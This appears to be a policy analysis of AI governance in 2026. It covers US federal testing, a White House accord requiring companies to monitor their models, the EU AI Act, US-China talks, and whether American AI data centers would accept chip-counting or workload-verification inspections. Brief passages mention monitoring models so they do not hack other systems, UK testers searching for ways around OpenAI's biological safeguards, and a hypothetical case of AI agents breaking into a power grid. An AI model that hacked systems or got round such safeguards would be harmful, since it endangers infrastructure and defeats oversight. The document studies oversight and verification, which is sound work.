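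### Federal testers and an unpublished framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government. Under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that the center's evaluators get access to models before and after their public release.

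In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, links the order to the models' growing cybersecurity risks. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had finished the review framework by the August 1 deadline and that it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

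On August 4 the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Companies that had missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join the process without having seen its rules.

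Some secrecy may be justified, because developers could train their models to pass hacking tests that were made public. But with this secrecy, foreign governments cannot tell whether an American model has passed a demanding review or an easy one. The government also classified its principles for applying the national-security exclusion in nuclear safeguards, which left outsiders with much the same problem.

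### The accord of September 29

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended but did not sign, although Microsoft had agreed to federal testing in May.

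The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they do not hack into other systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. The third layer is "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text of the accord reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The fourth is a committee of the board of directors, which will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

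Each company can apparently choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. The auditors will not be government inspectors, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

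On December 3, administration officials met with the six companies to set dates. According to a Reuters summary of the White House statement in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting.

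The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The standards will be internal, and the statement did not commit anyone to publishing them or the auditors' findings. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

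### Evaluators with desks and badges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company's offices. Anthropic would give them desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). The evaluators could publish their main findings about risks and incidents without Anthropic's editorial control, and could report "the access they received or didn't receive". Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they supported the plan and were willing to meet Amodei.

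Giving an evaluator a badge goes further in one respect than the arrangement at Magna, where Soviet officers spent years outside a rocket plant's fence. The evaluator can talk to the engineers and may notice that a team is working on something it has not mentioned. Because the evaluator has the right to report a refusal, the company also has a reason not to refuse too often. This is a mild version of what happened at General Dynamics in San Diego, where the final report included photographs of an unopened box.

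Unlike the Soviet officers, who inspected under a treaty, the evaluators have only a promise. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. He thinks Amodei's plan could last longer because it might persuade legislators not to regulate the companies. If so, the companies could lose interest in the plan once they no longer face the threat of legislation.

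### What American law can compel

State laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says California and New York laws require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results, along with a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois goes further and requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California adopted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes independent third-party evaluation. Anthropic wants federal law to require each developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

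The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand more. It is investigating several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. A company can contest such a demand but can't simply decline it. If a company had told customers that its model was safe while its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could ask for the tests. A consumer protection case might be harder to bring over a model that the company used only internally.

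None of these arrangements appears to give American officials a routine right to enter an AI laboratory for a safety inspection. By 1997, before the OPCW inspected American chemical plants, domestic workplace safety and environmental inspectors had been visiting them for decades. International inspections of AI laboratories would have no such precedent.

### British testers and company consent

Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests American models under agreements with the companies but has no statutory power to demand access. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

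The companies have sometimes given the institute access that the public does not have. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute non-public access to look for ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. A foreign government agency was examining the defenses of an American product with the company's help, and this seems to have caused no political trouble in Washington.

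The institute's early experience shows the limits of relying on consent. Companies had agreed at Bletchley Park that governments should test new models before release, but the press reported in April 2024 that several had still not given the institute access to do so. An agency that depends on consent also has some reason to be tactful, because a company it embarrasses can give it less access to the next model.

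In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. The office lets British evaluators work in the United States, near the companies they test, but it gives them no special right to enter those companies' buildings.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act relies less on voluntary cooperation. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to any company that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026.

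If the Commission believes that a California company's model poses a serious risk in Europe, it can first demand documents about how the company trained and tested the model. It can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through the company's API or other technical means, including access to the source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the company to restrict the model in Europe or withdraw it.

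None of these steps brings a European official to California, and the Act's provisions on evaluating models include no right to enter a company's offices. But the Commission may learn more from reading source code in Brussels than an inspector would from an escorted visit to the laboratory.

The protections that the United States wrote into earlier inspection regimes, such as section 307 and the national-security exclusion, would not shield American developers from the European Commission. The Commission's power depends on access to the European market, not on a treaty with the United States, so Congress had no opportunity to attach an exemption. A company that objects can challenge the Commission in the European courts or, as a last resort, stop selling its model in Europe.

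The United States has responded to European technology rules mainly with political and trade pressure. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. That April, the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which was meant to show companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act. In August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations that he considered discriminatory. In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from the United States over rules for online platforms.

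All this came before the Commission could fine a company for refusing an evaluation, and much of it concerned social media and taxes. It suggests that the US government would resist if the Commission forced an American company to hand over source code, but the companies have been more divided. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

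### American statements on international oversight

The Trump administration has been much blunter about international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 he led the American delegation to a summit in India, where it again rejected international efforts to govern AI, according to Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026). That month the United States was also one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence and has no power to inspect anything.

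The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), and Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a global system of governance. On September 21, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to an announcement by Stubb's office, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The supporters included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

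The signatories wanted companies to carry out mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. "Enable verification" could mean inspectors, but it could also mean shared testing methods or checks on information that companies submit.

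The United States did not sign the call. Neither did China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a government opposes inspection in particular. Britain, for example, runs one of the main government testing programs but did not sign. The call is not binding, and governments would have to negotiate the institution's powers from the beginning.

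American officials' statements are clearer evidence. In September Trump urged governments to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He added that "we won't allow that to happen", but also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

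Trump did not mention inspectors, and countries can use inspections to check limits they have chosen for themselves without creating an international regulator. But his administration voted against a panel of scientists, so it is unlikely to welcome a UN body with the right to enter American laboratories. Its accord shows that it accepts some outside scrutiny of AI companies, as long as the companies choose the auditor and no foreign authority takes part.

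Companies have some freedom to make international promises. On November 9, some of the largest AI companies joined Finland and other governments in a declaration in Paris (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

### The dialogue with China

The administration has been more willing to deal directly with Beijing. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews quotes both official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "SI" where Beijing uses "AI". The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither text mentions inspection or verification.

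On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went slightly further, saying he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each side could describe how it tests models without letting the other test any. The channel would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident.

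The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power network. Beijing would want to know at once whether it was under attack, and Washington could say it was not. But Beijing would have to trust that answer, because the channel gives Chinese officials no access to the company's records.

Even the hotline was unfinished when Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve the talks, but called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Shenzhen meeting produced no publicly known inspection arrangement.

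## How an inspection agreement for AI laboratories would fare in the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this, TechRadar reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance because the software in a drone can change overnight. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that even five years of serious work would make rules on AI weapons only partly verifiable. They think that governments could verify rules on the computing done in data centers after the same amount of work. Data centers are large and stationary, and inspectors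 can count the chips inside them.

### What inspectors would need to see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, which decided much of the American response to inspections for other weapons.

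Proposals for inspecting AI laboratories range from counting chips to placing inspectors throughout a company. A laboratory's most valuable secret is a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

| What inspectors do | What they see | Main secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Server halls and equipment lists | Total computing capacity, and where the military does its computing |
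| Check workloads | Power use and network traffic | Customer data, the timing of training runs, military work |
| Read training records | Code, logs and datasets | Training methods |
| Work throughout a laboratory | Nearly everything employees see | All of the above, and possibly model weights |

Counting chips needs the least technology. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data center with a declared list and set up cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart, who describe this method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), think governments could start immediately. Krawec, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), compares the list to the inventories of nuclear material that the IAEA receives, but rates the idea's feasibility as low because no organization has the power to demand such lists.

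A chip count reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models. But a rival could learn from it how much computing power the country could mobilize in a crisis, as Daley points out, and a visit could reveal which sites support national security work. A count also misses undeclared chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

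Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing. If an agreement limited large training runs, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary work such as answering users' questions. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements of power and other activity, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised the work. Researchers have started to collect data for such tests. The measurements for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), taken on an Nvidia H200, include training hidden inside declared work for users.

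To be more certain, inspectors would want a record of the data the chips processed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that such records contain business secrets and customer data. An American data center's customers may include hospitals, law firms and the Pentagon.

Some rules would require inspectors to read training records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes visits to developers that combine interviews with audits of documents and possibly code. One reason for going this far is that important research can use too few chips for inspectors to detect by counting them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new techniques in two leading models.

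Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. He also suggests full-time auditors, and points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the American government, so they are a precedent for full-time inspection but not for foreign inspectors. *Article IX* of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would place auditors from an international agency in selected high-risk organizations.

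AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) contains the most intrusive proposal. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could also question employees and inspect equipment. Even with read-only access, an inspector could learn a company's training methods.

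### A hypothetical agreement on data center visits

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree in 2028 to declare every data center with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s. Each may visit the other's sites 12 times a year, with three days' notice. Inspectors count the chips and compare them with the declaration, but they see no software. A data center at that threshold is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, so each government can check the other's list from space before sending inspectors.

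This would be a modest agreement. In Daley's example, which goes further, both countries would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories.

The President would first have to choose a legal form. Thirty-four senators could again block a treaty. Congress could instead approve the agreement by ordinary majorities in both chambers, as it did in 1972 with an interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, a president needs a treaty or an act of Congress before committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. But government lawyers could argue that counting chips does not limit anything, so the President can make the agreement alone. Soviet officials visited American chemical sites under the 1989 Wyoming agreement, which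 was not a treaty.

A president who expected opposition in the Senate would probably make the agreement without its consent. Inspections could then start quickly at data centers whose owners volunteered, but the government couldn't compel other owners to admit inspectors, and the next president could cancel the agreement. China would know this and might withhold some of its own sites from inspection.

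If the President chose a treaty, its opponents could attack its verifiability without objecting to inspections on principle. They could ask how many chips China might hide, and an honest witness would have to say that a site with 9,000 chips might escape notice. Daley warns that opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Senators willing to bargain could instead trade their votes for conditions. The table shows the conditions they might demand or write into the implementing legislation.

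| Likely clause | Precedent or guess |
|---|---|
| Military computing stays closed to inspectors | Precedent: the national-security exclusion in nuclear safeguards |
| Washington approves each inspector in advance | Precedent: missile treaties and nuclear safeguards |
| Experts assess what inspectors could learn before visits begin | Precedent: a Senate condition on the nuclear protocol |
| The President may refuse any visit | Precedent in section 307, but a guess here, because China would want the same right |
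| No chips, recordings or data leave the country for analysis | Adapted from the ban on exporting chemical samples |
| The President certifies high confidence in detecting Chinese violations | Weak precedent: the Senate struck a similar condition in 1997 |
| American obligations end if China refuses a visit | Guess |
| Servers stay covered if they contain chips that China may not buy | Guess, though missile inspectors also had to count covered objects |

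Congress would then have to require private companies to take part, and the law would need to specify which company at a shared data center declares the chips. Congress would have little to build on. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies even to report safety incidents to the government. They put the annual budget of the main federal AI testing center at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency would be an obvious choice to escort inspectors, since it did so under the missile treaties, but that too is a guess.

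Export controls would cause a less familiar problem, because under American rules, letting a foreigner inspect equipment can count as an export if he learns controlled technology from it. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times, and on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. A Chinese inspector in a new American data center would be near chips that the United States does not let China buy. Congress would have to exempt the inspectors from the export rules, or companies would have to cover the servers.

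Warrants would probably be a smaller obstacle. If an owner refused entry, the government could seek an administrative warrant on the neutral ground that the site exceeded the size limit, though a court might also want to hear from the tenants.

On a hypothetical seventh visit, Chinese inspectors go to a data center in Iowa that has declared 60,000 H100s. They count 48,000 in four halls and find the fifth locked. The escorts explain that it does classified work for the Pentagon and that the agreement excludes it. They offer a reading from the hall's electricity meter instead. At about one kilowatt per chip, the missing 12,000 chips should use 12 megawatts, but the meter shows 18. The difference could be other equipment or another 6,000 chips. The inspectors ask to look in from the doorway, and the escorts refuse.

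China could close a hall at one of its own sites the following month. A joint commission would probably meet in private, as one did under New START, and might agree to let inspectors count covered racks from the doorway, much as Russian and American inspectors counted covered warheads. If the commission failed, the visits might stop, as they did under New START. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would prevent this dispute, but the Pentagon would have to move its work out of commercial buildings before the first inspector arrived.

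### Refusal, a narrow bargain or no useful precedent

On one reading of the American record, Washington would refuse an AI inspection agreement or accept it with exemptions that leave inspectors little to see. Under the voluntary nuclear offer, the IAEA visited very few of the sites that the United States had listed. The biological protocol that the United States rejected involved a technology with some of the same problems as AI. Daley, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places computing clusters between missile silos and fermenters. A cluster is large and visible like a silo, but like a fermenter it can do commercial or military work.

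American opponents of AI treaties expect the same outcome. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that governments would need deep access to each other's models, data and code, and that they are "highly unlikely" to get it. They add that authoritarian countries would cheat while the United States kept its word. The risk of cheating is a good argument against relying on promises, but verification is meant to address it. Their point about access is stronger for laboratories than for server halls, because an inspector can count chips without seeing any code.

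The missile treaties support a more hopeful reading. Washington accepted inspectors when Moscow did too, when the questions had simple answers, and when it wanted to see something on the other side. A chip count would also give a simple answer. The Trump administration has rejected oversight by international bodies but is talking directly to Beijing. There is also some support at home. According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the government on July 28, 2026, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

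The weak point of such an agreement is what Washington would get in return. The INF Treaty opened far more Soviet sites than Western ones, but a data center agreement would probably open more American sites than Chinese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million frontier chips attributed to China, about 5.5 percent of the world total. Even if the true number is several times higher, Chinese inspectors would see more in the United States than Americans would see in China. American inspectors would also visit only declared sites, although the United States would probably be most worried about a secret one. Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in chips, and Daley concludes that a country that thinks its lead will last has little reason to accept monitoring.

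The conditions that made the missile treaties possible are therefore mostly missing in 2026. They could appear if China caught up or if an accident frightened both governments.

A skeptic could answer that neither set of cases is a good guide to AI. A Soviet officer at Magna could take home the dimensions of a rocket stage but not a working rocket, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Unlike the contractors that hosted Soviet inspectors, AI companies also have many customers besides the Pentagon and can afford to fight a law they dislike.

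The difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Chemical companies, which were also private, accepted international inspectors, and biotechnology companies already faced a similar danger of copying with their living strains. That danger is serious if inspectors are allowed to log in to a laboratory's systems, but slight if they only walk past covered servers with an equipment list.

AI Frontiers argues that even the most intrusive inspections would do little harm, because employees change jobs constantly and foreign governments can already steal most of what they want. But inspectors could learn more than thieves, who usually get only fragments and cannot ask an engineer to explain them. Any president would also find it hard to defend the agreement to the Senate by saying that American secrets were already lost.

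The hopeful reading best fits inspections that only count chips, though it does not apply even to those yet. Any inspection that brings foreigners inside a laboratory fits the pessimistic reading better. The skeptic's argument is mainly a reason to be less confident in both readings as AI changes. For example, Daley points out that better AI may let a rival extract secrets from inspection data that seemed harmless when it was collected.

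### Whether sealed devices would remove the objections

Engineers hope to check workloads without showing inspectors any secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would turn the passing data into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change at all but do not reveal the original. The foreign inspectors would keep only the hashes.

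Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The company would send the matching data to a secure data center that both countries trust. The center would check that the data fit the hashes, rerun the declared work and report whether the results agreed. Inspectors would learn whether the company had told the truth, but not what its customers had asked or how its model worked.

Random checks work well because a cheater can't predict which records the inspectors will pick. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

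1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, compared with 27 percent for checking 320.

This would address much of the companies' concern about customer data and trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to enter the building to check that no unmonitored cable leaves the site. Cankaya and colleagues also say that devices at the edge of the cluster can stop a company from sending out the results of secret work, but can't directly stop it from doing the work.

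The technology is still limited to designs and small trials. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on a single rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo's progress report, as summarized in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, says that the underlying methods have advanced a lot, but that the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of taps and physical audits are all "not on track". Nobody has started testing the repeated-computation system for weaknesses by attacking it. Both firms work on this technology and have reason to sound optimistic, so their unfavorable assessments are fairly credible.

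Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that organizations can inspect code together and then run it on private data without revealing that data to one another. But those three were cooperating, whereas a treaty would have to work against a government that wanted to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. On November 24, 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. It concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

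Scher and Thiergart note that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. Until devices that can check AI workloads are ready, an agreement to check those workloads would therefore need more foreign inspectors in American buildings, which American officials and legislators have usually resisted.

Several objections would remain even if the devices were finished. The first concerns where to put the trusted data center. China might not trust results from one in Nevada, but one in Singapore would require American companies to send some of their most sensitive records abroad for analysis, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention provided for sending chemical samples abroad. Congress banned the export of those samples and would probably ban the export of the records too.

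The Pentagon would probably also object to foreign-approved devices on cables that carry its data, even if engineers could show that only hashes left the building. The hashes would be safe, but their timing could reveal when a military project was busy. Daley writes that nobody has yet shown that such monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from everything else when the opponent is a powerful state.

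Sovereigntists would object for a different reason. Even with sealed devices reporting to Beijing, someone would still need the final say on whether inspectors could enter after an alarm. Many companies and some security officials might therefore accept the devices, but probably few senators who oppose international authority on principle would.

### Predictions to 2035

The confidence figures below are judgments rather than calculations, based on a handful of inspection regimes and on American politics in late 2026. Each prediction is scored by whether the event has happened by the date given.

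| Prediction | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement in force gives Chinese or international inspectors a right to enter an American AI laboratory or data center | December 31, 2027 | 98% |
| The same is still true | December 31, 2030 | 90% |
| Washington and Beijing both publicly confirm that their AI incident channel is operating | June 30, 2027 | 60% |
| Congress gives federal officials a routine right to enter AI laboratories for safety inspections | December 31, 2028 | 8% |
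| An American AI developer confirms that an employee of a foreign government agency has worked in its offices as an evaluator for at least a month | December 31, 2028 | 35% |
| American and Chinese government experts take part in a publicly announced joint test of AI verification equipment | December 31, 2028 | 12% |
| Taps and repeated computations monitor at least 1,000 AI chips in commercial use, and the operator publishes the results | December 31, 2028 | 30% |
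| If the United States accepts foreign or international inspectors at AI sites, the agreement or American law lets it keep them away from military computing | December 31, 2035 | 95% |
| If it accepts them, the first agreement uses the other government's officials and not an international inspectorate | December 31, 2035 | 70% |

The first prediction is close to certain because no negotiations on inspections are publicly known. Even the incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), although Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed it in September. Lee and Hedlin also expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

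The figure for 2030 is lower because inspection politics can change quickly, as happened after Gorbachev came to power. A serious AI accident that harmed both countries could have a similar effect, and a new president will take office in January 2029.

The 95 percent confidence in a military exemption is based on a long series of American proposals that protected the government's most sensitive work, starting with Johnson's offer in 1967. The main exception is the 1984 draft on chemical weapons, which would have allowed unrestricted access, but the United States later dropped that provision.
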